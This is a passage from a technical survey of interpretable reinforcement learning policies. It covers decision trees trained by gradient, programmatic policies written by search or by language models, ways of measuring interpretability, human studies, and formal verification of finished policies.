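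Demirović and colleagues can guarantee that no tree built from the listed thresholds does better than the one their method finds, from the chosen starting states. If no such tree meets the specification, they can prove that too. The guarantee doesn't extend to other starting states, and the method doesn't yet work in environments that involve chance.

### Training a tree by gradient

Neural networks learn from samples of experience without a model, even in environments that involve chance, but trees can't learn in the same way because their thresholds give no gradient. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) used soft trees to avoid this problem. A soft test sends a state partly down each branch, so even a small change to a threshold affects the output. But a soft test usually combines several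 features and is hard to read, so people convert the soft tree into an ordinary one after training.

This conversion can greatly reduce the reward a tree earns. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) report that their soft tree earned the maximum of 500 on their version of cart-pole, but only 128 after conversion.

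SYMPOL trains an ordinary tree from the start. Each test passes the difference between the feature and the threshold through a smooth S-shaped curve, then rounds the result to 0 or 1. The agent acts on the rounded value. When the algorithm computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve. It handles the choice of feature the same way. The gradient is only approximate, but the rewards during training come from the same tree that people read afterwards.

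SYMPOL trains the tree with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy changes at each update. A neural network estimates the values of states during training, but only the tree chooses actions. Changing a test near the top of the tree can send many states down different paths, which makes learning unstable. SYMPOL therefore increases the number of steps used for each update as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial number. Training took under 30 seconds per million steps, about the same as for a neural network.

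Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees copied from a neural network by a simplified form of VIPER. The scores are averages over five training runs with five test episodes each, and higher scores are better.

| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
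| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes after redundant branches were removed, compared with 60.3 for the copied trees of depth five and 291.6 for those of depth eight. Direct training made the most difference on the pendulum. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL scored higher than the copied trees but far below the network. Ringer and Tokic's much higher scores on the continuous version of Lunar Lander suggest that a tree may need more or different tests for this task.

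Marton and colleagues also used a tree to find a flaw in what an agent had learned. In DistShift, a grid puzzle, the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the same corner. The agent solved the puzzle, but its tree only had tests for following the wall and avoiding lava, and none for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as agents with neural networks did. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that checked for the goal. The designers of DistShift built it to expose this kind of flaw, so Marton and colleagues had some idea of what to look for.

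### Treating each test as an action

In SYMPOL, the designer must set the tree's maximum depth before training. In 2021, Topin and colleagues proposed letting the agent choose the tree's size. Their iterative bounding MDP adds an action for each possible test. The agent starts each decision knowing only each feature's range. It can run a test, such as whether x is at most 1, which narrows the range, or take an ordinary action, which changes the state and resets the ranges. Each test earns a fixed reward or penalty, ζ, which controls how large a tree is worth building.

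Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, illustrate this with a grid of four cells and a goal at the bottom right. The agent starts at the top left and tests whether x is at most 1. It is, so the agent moves right. It tests again, finds that x is now greater than 1, and moves down to the goal. This policy is a tree with one test, which sends the agent right if x is at most 1 and down otherwise.

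The agent's policy is a tree only if its choices depend solely on the current ranges. An agent that could see its exact position would have no reason to ask questions, and one that remembered earlier answers could behave differently at the same node. Kohler and colleagues point out that samples from the environment are enough for the method, although some researchers have said it needs a complete model.

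They argue, however, that hiding the state makes the problem very hard. The agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which several states look the same, and has to solve it without memory. After every move in the grid, the agent has no information about which of the four cells it is in. The value of an action is therefore an average over the four cells, weighted by how often the policy visits each. When the agent changes its policy, the weights change too, which can alter the values of all its other choices. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which improves a policy by gradually updating estimates of its Q-values, can then fail to settle on a good policy.

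Unlike an ordinary MDP, this problem may have no single policy that is best in every state. An agent in the top right cell would do best to go down at once, but it has to ask a question first because it doesn't know where it is. For some values of ζ, choosing randomly between right and down beats every fixed rule, but a random policy doesn't give an ordinary tree. Finding the best fixed rule without memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

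Kohler and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning algorithms on the four-cell grid, where the tree with one test is best whenever ζ is between 0 and 1. They trained each algorithm 100 times for each of 100 values of ζ in this range. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which repeats the same move for ever. In another experiment with many training settings, Q-learning found the best tree in 3% of runs. It found the best policy in about half of the runs when the agent could see the full state. Giving the value estimates access to the hidden state during training, as Topin and colleagues had done, helped but didn't solve the problem.

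As a check, they also tested the algorithms on classification, where the agent only labels data points and its actions don't affect which point comes next. Here the hidden state causes no difficulty, and the algorithms consistently found the best tree. Classification also removes the need to plan ahead, so this result alone doesn't show that partial observability causes the difficulty. The grid comparison is stronger evidence because the agent had the same questions and moves in both cases.

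Errors in neural networks can add to the problem. In an earlier paper, *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) found that versions with neural networks couldn't reliably learn to classify 16 points, although a tree of depth two classifies them perfectly. They traced the failure mainly to the networks' approximations of the policy and the Q-function.

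Researchers disagree about how the method compares with imitation. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as significantly better than VIPER for small trees. But when Kohler and colleagues repeated Topin and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, they found it clearly more limited than VIPER. Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on imitation or on trees with a fixed layout, such as SYMPOL's.

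## Learning policies written as programs

Each path through a decision tree usually ends in a fixed action, so a tree can't calculate how far to turn a steering wheel or repeat a manoeuvre until it works. A program can do both, but programs are harder to search for, because even a short one combines structural choices, such as where to put a loop, with numerical constants that may only work within a narrow range. Earlier researchers kept the search manageable by designing a small language for each kind of task. Newer methods use a language model to write the policy, usually in Python.

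### A small language for driving

A grammar is a set of rules that determines which programs a language allows. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, designed one for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. It is built around the PID controller, a standard feedback rule for keeping a measurement close to a target. The controller adds three terms, each multiplied by a constant:

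- P (proportional) is the target minus the current sensor reading.
- I (integral) is the sum of the last five such gaps.
- D (derivative) is the previous reading minus the current one.

The grammar then has three main rules:

- A controller C has the form c₁P + c₂I + c₃D.
- A condition B tests whether a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above zero. "And" and "or" can join several conditions.
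- A program E is either a controller C or "if B then E else E".

The last rule allows programs inside programs, so if-statements can be nested to any depth. Verma and colleagues call such a restricted grammar a sketch. The designer decides in advance that the car will switch between PID controllers, and the search has to find the sensors, conditions and constants.

One of the programs they found controls the accelerator on a track called Aalborg. In simpler notation, it is:

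```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five gaps)
             + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm)
```

The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. In plain words, it aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. It accelerates more when the engine is further below its target, and a little more if it has been below for a while. It eases off when the engine speed is rising quickly. If the engine has been running steadily at 0.42, the program outputs about 0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere. A rise from 0.41 to 0.42 in a single step subtracts 0.49 from the output, so the term that responds to changes in engine speed often matters most.

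### NDPS: searching near an oracle

Verma and colleagues' search method, NDPS (Neurally Directed Program Search), needs a sketch, a simulator and a trained neural network as the oracle. It works as follows:

1. Let the oracle drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. Generate several programs that imitate these actions, test each on the track and start from the one with the highest reward.
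3. Drive a lap with the current program and add the oracle's answers to the data, as in DAGGER.
4. Create variants of the program by removing parts and regrowing them according to the grammar, trying shorter variants first.
5. Tune each variant's constants to match the oracle. Bayesian optimisation does this by using the results so far to predict which values are worth trying next.
6. Keep the closest match and return to step 3, stopping when the reward no longer improves.

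On the easier of two tracks, the resulting program took 62 seconds per lap, against 54 for the network. On Aalborg, the harder track, it took 159 seconds, against 110. Without the oracle, the search found only a much slower program for the easier track and none that could finish on Aalborg. Without the sketch, or without step 3, 12 hours of searching found no program that could complete either track. Removing the if-statements mattered less, adding about six seconds on Aalborg and almost nothing on the easier track.

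NDPS is sensitive to its starting program because it only searches nearby variants. It also depends on the oracle, which may drive in a way that no short program can copy.

### PROPEL: keeping the oracle within reach

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) tries to close this gap by training the oracle and the program together. Its method, PROPEL, starts with a simple program and repeats two steps. It first adds a small neural correction to the program's output and trains the correction by reinforcement learning while the program stays fixed. It then looks for a new program that imitates the combined policy. Each oracle therefore begins as a slightly modified program, which should make it easier to copy than a network trained from scratch.

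Verma and colleagues proved a bound on how far the programs' average cost over T rounds can exceed the cost of the best program in the language:

average cost − best cost = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

Here σ measures the noise in the training updates, β their systematic error and ε the error in copying the combined policy. More rounds can't remove the effects of ε and β, but these errors don't build up from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which may not hold in a real task.

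The next table gives median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs, and the share of runs that ended in a crash. There is no lap time where more than half of the runs crashed. PROPEL can produce either programs or decision trees.

| Track | Starting program | Neural network | NDPS | PROPEL, program | PROPEL, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
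| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | – (68%) | – (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | 403 (0%) | – (92%) | – (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS crashed exactly as often as the network it copied, while PROPEL crashed much less often. However, some of this improvement came from PROPEL's starting program, a slow, hand-written controller that never crashed. When the researchers started PROPEL from a trained network instead, it failed on several tracks. The trees were faster than the programs on every track, so the PID language brought no gain in speed.

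### LEAPS: searching a space of vectors

Unlike the TORCS language, the language used in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has loops. Its programs control Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. They can use if-statements, "while" loops and "repeat" loops, along with five actions, such as moving forward, and five perceptions, such as whether the way ahead is clear.

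Searching such programs directly is difficult because changing one word can completely change the robot's behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues' method, LEAPS, first learns to represent programs as vectors, or lists of numbers. It trains on 35,000 programs from a set of 50,000 random ones. One neural network, the encoder, turns each program into a vector, and another, the decoder, turns the vector back into a program. Training rewards the networks for reproducing both the program's text and its behaviour, since programs with different text, such as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move", can do the same thing.

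To solve a task, LEAPS samples a batch of vectors, decodes them into programs and runs each one. It then samples new vectors near those whose programs earned the most reward, and repeats. It needs no oracle, and the same vector space works for every Karel task.

The table shows average returns, where 1 is the maximum. One neural network received the whole grid as input, while the other received only the same perceptions as the programs.

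| Task | LEAPS | Network, whole grid | Network, same perceptions | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Top up markers | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Clean house | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Harvest every square | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Loops make the biggest difference in stair climbing, where the robot has to repeat the same four steps until it reaches the goal. VIPER's trees can't represent this loop. Harvesting is hard for LEAPS because the program Trivedi and colleagues wrote by hand to solve it is longer and more complex than most of the random training programs. The vector space is also less orderly than is ideal for LEAPS. The behaviour of test programs matched that of their ten nearest neighbours with an average score of 0.27 out of 1, only slightly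 better than the 0.22 from training on text alone.

### State machines with a teacher

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, learned finite-state machines for tasks that require repetition. In one example, a car has to leave a tight parking space. The learned policy has three main modes:

- Drive forward and left until the car in front is within 0.31.
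- Reverse and steer right until the car behind is within 0.33, then return to the first mode.
- Once clear of the space, drive forward and right until the car is parallel to the lane.

The policy repeats the first two modes as often as the space requires, so the number of manoeuvres doesn't have to be specified in advance.

A state machine is hard to learn from ordinary pairs of states and actions because the data doesn't show which mode the policy was in. Inala and colleagues use a teacher that plans a separate solution for each starting position. Each solution is a fixed sequence of actions with durations, such as "forward for two seconds, then back for one". The student, which is the state machine, groups similar segments into modes and looks for conditions that explain when the teacher switched between them. The teacher then plans again, favouring solutions close to what the student would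 do, and the cycle repeats. In an example with two starting positions, the student's scores rose from −0.30 and −0.36 after the first cycle to −0.15 and −0.04 after the second, where zero means it reached the goal safely.

When the researchers optimised the state machine's numerical parameters directly, without a teacher, the state machine performed poorly even on the training tasks. But the teacher needs a model of how the system moves. The number of possible connections between modes also grows exponentially with the number of modes, and none of the six tasks needed more than four modes.

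The papers on NDPS, PROPEL, LEAPS and state machines all report that their policies do better than neural networks in conditions not seen during training. However, in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) found that simple changes to the networks' training can close the gap.

### Language models as program writers

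Language models trained on large amounts of code can propose a plausible controller without a sketch or an oracle, but they are worse at choosing exact constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write the program and a separate search to tune its numbers. A 7-billion-parameter model is given two earlier programs and writes an improved one. The system then replaces every number in the new program with an adjustable parameter and tries 100 rounds of small random changes, keeping those that raise the reward. The best programs go into later prompts.

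Tuning the numbers helped on all five tasks, and most on the harder ones. The reward rose from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum, and from 34 to 153 for a simulated four-legged robot. All the final policies had fewer than 35 lines, but short code isn't always clear. The program for catching a ball in a cup moves the cup sideways only if its distance from the ball is greater than −12.071. A distance can't be negative, so this test is always true and has no effect.

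### Code to Control

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses one method for games and another for simulated robots. In the games, a language model writes the whole Python controller, including its constants. The controller receives the position, size and velocity of each object instead of the screen image. After the controller plays one episode, the language model revises the code using the score and what happened in the episode. Each run lasts 20 episodes and keeps the best controller.

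In Pong, an early controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped once it was within 8 pixels. The paddle kept arriving late, so the language model changed the target to where the ball would be five time steps later:

```
predicted_ball_y = ball.y + ball.dy * 5
```

It also reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode, close to the maximum of 21. By then the run had used seven calls to the language model and 25,312 steps of play. The final program doesn't refer to the opponent, so it can't rely on the shortcut that Kohler and colleagues had to edit out of their Pong tree.

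Code to Control scored higher than PPO on all six Atari games when PPO was limited to 100,000 steps of play. After 20 million steps, PPO was ahead on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still behind on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. Ahmed and colleagues report the median, over three runs, of each run's best episode, so these scores may overstate how well the programs play on average. The prompt contained no rules or demonstrations, but object names such as "ball" could have helped the language model use what it already knew about these games.

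The finished programs are fast because they run without the language model. They took 11.4 microseconds to choose an action, while PPO's network took 76.5 microseconds. WorldCoder, which plans ahead using a model of the game written in code, took 46 milliseconds, and a system that calls a language model for every action took 1.29 seconds.

Revisions often made the program worse. Of the 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best so far in their run, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the episode before. If the revisions had no effect and the scores came in random order, about 82% would fall below the best so far, ignoring ties, so the steady improvement across revisions was modest. Half of the runs had found their best controller by about the fifth episode. Later revisions continued from the latest program even when an earlier one was better. None of the programs crashed or returned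 an invalid action, so the problem was poor strategy.

For the robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the language model writes 14 features instead of a complete controller. For the half-cheetah, these include its forward speed, the angle of its body and a repeating signal that can set a rhythm. The motor commands are weighted sums of the features:

action = clip(W φ(o, t))

φ(o, t) is the list of features, calculated from the observation o and the time t and rescaled to a similar range. W is a table of weights, and "clip" keeps each command within the motor's limits. Random search fits W by making small random changes to the weights and moving towards those that raise the return. The system tries six separate lists of features and keeps the best result. Unlike in Atari, the language model never learns how well its features worked.

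The half-cheetah policy is less transparent than the Pong program. Its features are readable, but its behaviour also depends on 84 fitted weights, 14 for each of the six motors.

Code to Control beat two methods that plan with models written by a language model on nine of the ten MuJoCo tasks. On six, it also beat a planner with access to the real simulator. The table covers five of the ten and includes the distance each robot travelled.

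| Robot | Code to Control | Better of the two planning methods | Planner with real simulator | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,959 | −69 | 893 | 212.6 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | −11 | 318 | 12.8 m |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 229 | 1.5 m |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 335 | 3.1 m |
| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 1,861 | −0.4 m |

Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid receive a reward at every step for staying upright, so they can score well while hardly moving. The half-cheetah and the swimmer earn reward only for moving forward, so their results are more convincing. Ahmed and colleagues didn't compare their results on the robots with PPO's. Ringer and Tokic's network earned more than twice as much reward on the half-cheetah as Ahmed and colleagues' policy, although the two versions of the task may differ.

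Keeping the code fixed and fitting only the numbers can also help a program adapt to new physics, as Ahmed and colleagues showed with the game Flappy Bird.

### Evolving a lunar lander

Code to Control revises one program at a time, whereas *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a population of ten programs. A language model changes or combines the better programs, the system tests each new program over ten episodes, and the best programs go into the next generation.

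They compared three ways of prompting the language model on Lunar Lander, with about 45 calls each. Two produced average rewards below 10, while the third, EvoEngineer, reached 67. Its prompts also describe how earlier programs failed and include hints about the task, so part of its advantage comes from extra human knowledge.

EvoEngineer used about 200 calls to produce a 59-line program that landed successfully in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO after a similar amount of simulated flight. If the success rates come from ten test episodes, like the scores used for selection, the difference is one landing. The program's average reward was 144, compared with 214 for PPO.

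The program's strategy is easy to follow. It divides the descent into three stages and fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 in the highest stage, 0.5 in the middle or 0.2 near the ground. It uses further tests to correct the craft's tilt and sideways drift.

### Expressive programs and proof

Small languages limit what a program can do, which makes it easier to prove things about the program. Programs in the TORCS sketch consist of linear formulas and linear conditions, which SMT solvers handle well. Verma and colleagues proved that the accelerator program shown earlier responds smoothly when the engine speed is almost steady. Specifically, if the changes between the last six readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

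This can be checked by hand. The D term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29, and the P term by 3.97 × 0.006, or about 0.02. If the car also enters or leaves the centre strip, the target changes by 0.04, which adds 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.16. The I term adds about 0.002. The total is less than 0.48.

Verma and colleagues verified a smoothness property of a PROPEL program in 0.49 seconds. The result concerns the program alone, so it does not show that the car it controls will stay on the track.

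Python makes it easier to find a good policy because the language model can use whatever structure suits the task. But no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary Python program has a given property, or even whether it will finish. Individual programs may still be simple enough to verify. The Pong controller uses a few comparisons and one multiplication, and the excerpt that Guo and colleagues print from the lunar lander program is essentially a decision tree, so a solver could probably verify both.

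These searches reward programs for scoring highly, but not for being easy to verify. One of Bosio and colleagues' walking programs adds random noise to its actions, and Code to Control's prompt for robots lets programs store information between steps, both of which make a proof harder.

Bosio and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues all describe their programs as interpretable. Guo and colleagues also say theirs can be formally verified, but none of the three groups proved any properties of the programs they produced.

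Some related work does include proofs. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), an SMT solver checks robot code written by a language model and sends any violations back for correction. But a language model also writes the specification from the user's instruction. If the specification doesn't match what the user meant, the wrong code can pass the check.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models write planning programs together with proofs of completeness, meaning that a program finds a plan for every solvable problem in its domain. The proof checker Lean verifies each proof. The method is for planning rather than reinforcement learning, and it requires an exact formal description of the domain, which the language model receives in its prompt. The language model in Code to Control gets no such description of its games and must infer the rules from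 play.

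## How interpretability is measured and what it costs

When researchers call a policy interpretable, they can mean quite different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated several senses of the word, and later work such as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses them. Two matter most for policies:

- A policy is simulatable if a person can take a state and work through every step to the action in a reasonable time.
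- A policy is decomposable if each input, number and calculation in it has a meaning that a person can grasp by itself.

Lipton's other sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method, for example whether it is guaranteed to reach a unique solution. Many papers ignore these distinctions and report only that a policy is small.

A policy can be simulatable without being decomposable. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man from screen images. A neural network condensed the images into 16 numerical features, and a decision tree learned to predict the agent's action from them. In one state, the tree checks whether F13 is at most 0.81 (it is 6.81), whether F7 is at most 1.97 (it is 0) and whether F11 is at most 20.08 (it is 11.71), then predicts action 7. Anyone can follow these three comparisons, but the features have no descriptive names, so a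 reader can't tell whether F13 relates to a ghost, a pellet or something else. In the same paper's Lunar Lander experiments, the features are physical quantities such as velocity and angle, so each test has a plain meaning.

Named features can still mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, so the weight alone doesn't show how vaccination affects that risk.

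### Why node counts mislead

A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests, but finding an action takes only six of them. The same 63 tests could instead form a decision list, a tree with the same number of nodes in which each test either gives an action or passes the state to the next test. Some states would then need all 63 tests.

Lipton therefore separated the size of the whole model from the work needed for a single output. Which one matters depends on the reader's question. In the largest of the multi-agent communication trees described earlier, checking one action takes at most 20 comparisons, but finding every situation in which an agent takes that action could require reading all of the tree's roughly 4,200 tests.

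The two measures can also rank policies differently. Cart-pole has four features and two actions, so a network with two hidden layers of four units has 50 adjustable numbers, slightly fewer than the 63 thresholds in the balanced tree. But the network needs 40 multiplications per decision, while the tree needs six comparisons.

Node counts also depend on how a tool turns a policy into a tree. In one of Kinská and colleagues' models, several processes compete for a shared resource. An earlier version of their tool needed 171,373 nodes for this model, not because the task was difficult but because the tool recorded the solver's arbitrary choice in every state. One node was enough, since all choices were equally good.

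### Comparing thousands of policies without people

Studies with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues, in the 2025 study that produced the Mountain Car program, looked for measurements that a computer could make. They started from trained neural networks and used imitation to distil them into about 40,000 simpler policies. The tasks included classic control problems such as Mountain Car, simulated robots, and Atari games in which the policy receives a list of objects instead of the screen image. There were four kinds of policy:

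- linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of the features
- ordinary decision trees, which test one feature at a time
- oblique decision trees, which can test combinations of features
- small neural networks.

They rewrote every policy as a plain program in which each calculation appears separately. Otherwise, a network would have an unfair advantage, since numerical libraries carry out many of its multiplications at once. They then measured the time each program took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the work of computing it by hand, and the program's size, as a stand-in for the work of reading it in full.

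These measurements led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which had found trees easier to follow than networks. No single kind of policy had the best balance of interpretability and reward on every task. Some of the more interpretable policies earned more reward than less interpretable ones.

Running time and program size are only proxies for interpretability. They count a test on a ball's height and a test on an unnamed feature as equally easy to understand, so they measure something close to simulatability but not decomposability. They agree with user studies on the broad ranking, but that doesn't show that a program that runs 10% faster is easier for a person to follow.

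### Are readable policies easier to verify?

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long it takes to prove properties of the small networks. These were ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. They gave a solver 500 random queries and reported the times for those where it proved that no state met the query's conditions. These cases are informative because the solver has to rule out every possibility, whereas it can stop early if it finds an example. Verification time rose steeply with network size.

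Larger networks are harder to verify because each hidden unit is either on or off, and a solver may have to consider every combination. Eight units have 256 combinations, and 32 units have about 4.3 billion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

This supports the belief that small networks are easier to verify than large ones. It is weaker evidence that readable policies in general are easier to verify, because the experiment included no trees. Ordinary trees do make properties of a single decision easier to check, because each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states. A verifier can check the leaves one by one, and doubling the number of leaves only doubles the work. This depends on the tree's form, not on whether anybody can understand it, so the Ms. Pac-Man tree with unnamed features would be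 just as quick to check as one with named features. However, a proof about F13 would mean little without also analysing the network that computes it.

### Studies with human readers

Silva and colleagues ran one of the early user studies of readable policies. They gave 15 people three cart-pole policies, which were a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network, and asked them to work out each policy's action in five states. Participants finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. The researchers had made the network easier to work through by removing its non-linear functions and simplifying its weights. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. But the study was small, used one simple task, and compared times and ratings rather than the number of correct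 answers.

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study that did measure correct answers. The researchers recruited 231 people online and showed them videos of a simulated car on a motorway. Participants first predicted the car's next actions in four short clips using only what they had seen. They then made four more predictions using a decision tree, a program, a text description or a simplified version of the text.

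Participants got an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four predictions right with the tree than with either text, but they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. People with little background in computer science, however, predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". A policy that a programmer can read may therefore not be readable to a doctor or a driver. The mismatch between ratings and prediction scores also weakens evidence based on ratings alone, such as the survey of 19 practitioners about INTERPRETER's Pong policy.

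Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace the Ms. Pac-Man tree in four trials, and measured their accuracy, speed and trust. A participant could get every answer right by comparing numbers, without knowing what the features represent. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested for more than this. People chose a formula's output from several options, and also answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes. A comparable question about a policy would be what Ms. Pac-Man does as a ghost comes closer.

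None of the three policy studies asked participants to find a fault in a policy, although one of the main reasons to read a policy is to spot a wrongly learned goal. Human studies of any kind are rare across explainable AI. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers in the field, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a human study.

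### When readability costs reward

Limiting a policy to a readable form can never raise the best possible return, because the best readable policy is also available to somebody searching without the limit. If J(π) is the return of policy π, the unavoidable cost of using trees with at most k tests is:

cost(k) = max J(π) over all policies − max J(π) over trees with at most k tests

This loss in return is never negative, and it can't grow as k increases. For the factory machine, going from no tests to one test for wear reduces the loss from about 8% of the best return to zero.

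In practice, researchers compare the policies that their training methods happen to find, so a readable policy can score higher than an unreadable one. In Silva and colleagues' experiments, this happened in some cases but not others. The table gives average rewards for the best agents from a range of sizes. The readable trees are soft trees converted into ordinary ones. The copied trees learned from recordings of the best agent in each task.

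| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Readable tree | Copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

In wildfire tracking, two drones try to stay close to two spreading fires. The readable tree did much better than the network. A large enough network could represent nearly the same policy, so training must have failed to find such a policy. The tree only moves the drones north or west, which works because the fires always spread from the south-east to the north-west.

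The training method made a large difference in the cart-pole row, where the readable tree lost almost no reward and the copied tree lost 87%. Silva and colleagues' 499.5 may partly reflect their choice of the best agents, since Marton and colleagues' soft tree lost most of its reward in the same kind of conversion. On Lunar Lander, the soft tree beat the network, and the loss came entirely from converting the soft tree into a readable one. This doesn't show that every readable tree must do badly there.

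The form of the policy also has to suit the task. In Qian and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, a tree achieved 81.8% of the return of a network trained with PPO, while logistic regression, which gives each action a score based on a weighted sum of the features, achieved 99.1%. With a weaker network trained by DQN, a form of Q-learning, the tree agreed with the network in 78% of states, compared with 73% for logistic regression. Yet the tree achieved only 45.6% of the network's return, while logistic regression achieved almost twice the network's return.

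Linear regression, another simple form, failed badly. It predicts the action's number and rounds it, so an output of 6.76 becomes action 7. But the numbers are only labels, and an action numbered halfway between two good ones may be useless. In Road Runner, an Atari game with 18 actions, linear regression kept almost none of the return, while trees kept about 99% and 103% for two of the three networks. The third network always chose the same action, so it was not a useful test.

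For small planning problems with a known model, interpretable policies often lose almost no performance, as was the case for most of Vos and Verwer's seven-test trees. Kinská and colleagues found trees of at most 15 nodes for 15 of their 38 models when they allowed no loss, and for 28 when they allowed a loss of one in a million. Part of this increase may be due to numerical problems that kept the tool from handling some models at zero loss. Raising the allowed loss to 0.01 added only two models.

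Results are less favourable on harder control tasks. *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis, tested trees on a standard set of tasks in which the agent learns only from recorded data. Compact trees lost a significant amount of reward, and trees large enough to compete were impractical for a person to audit. This matches Bastani and colleagues' experience with the half-cheetah task.

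Much of the difference between tasks comes from the features the policy receives. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of state features was important in predicting how well a task allows a policy to be both simple and successful. The wildfire tree received just six values for each drone, including its distance to each fire, so someone had already turned a map into useful quantities. If the factory's tree couldn't observe wear, no number of extra tests would reduce its 8% loss.

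Taking the features from a neural network can keep the reward high, but it moves the unreadable part to an earlier stage. Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man trees matched the returns of the PPO and DQN networks almost exactly, using the 16 unnamed numbers. Lipton observed a similar trade-off between linear models and deep networks. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to compete, while networks can work with raw inputs that people understand, such as image pixels.

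## Proving properties of a finished policy

Once training is over, the policy is a fixed function that researchers can analyse without running it. They can check single decisions, to see whether the policy ever takes a forbidden action in some region of states, or sequences of decisions, to see whether it can ever reach a bad state. Marzari and colleagues call these step-wise and multi-step verification, and a policy can pass the first but fail the second.

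### A safe rule that still leads to a crash

Take a robot that drives straight towards a wall and observes its distance in metres and its speed in metres per step. Accelerating adds 1 to the speed, braking subtracts 1 until the robot stands still, and the robot then moves forward by its new speed. Its policy is a small tree:

```
if distance <= 4:
    brake
elif speed <= 2.5:
    accelerate
else:
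    brake
```

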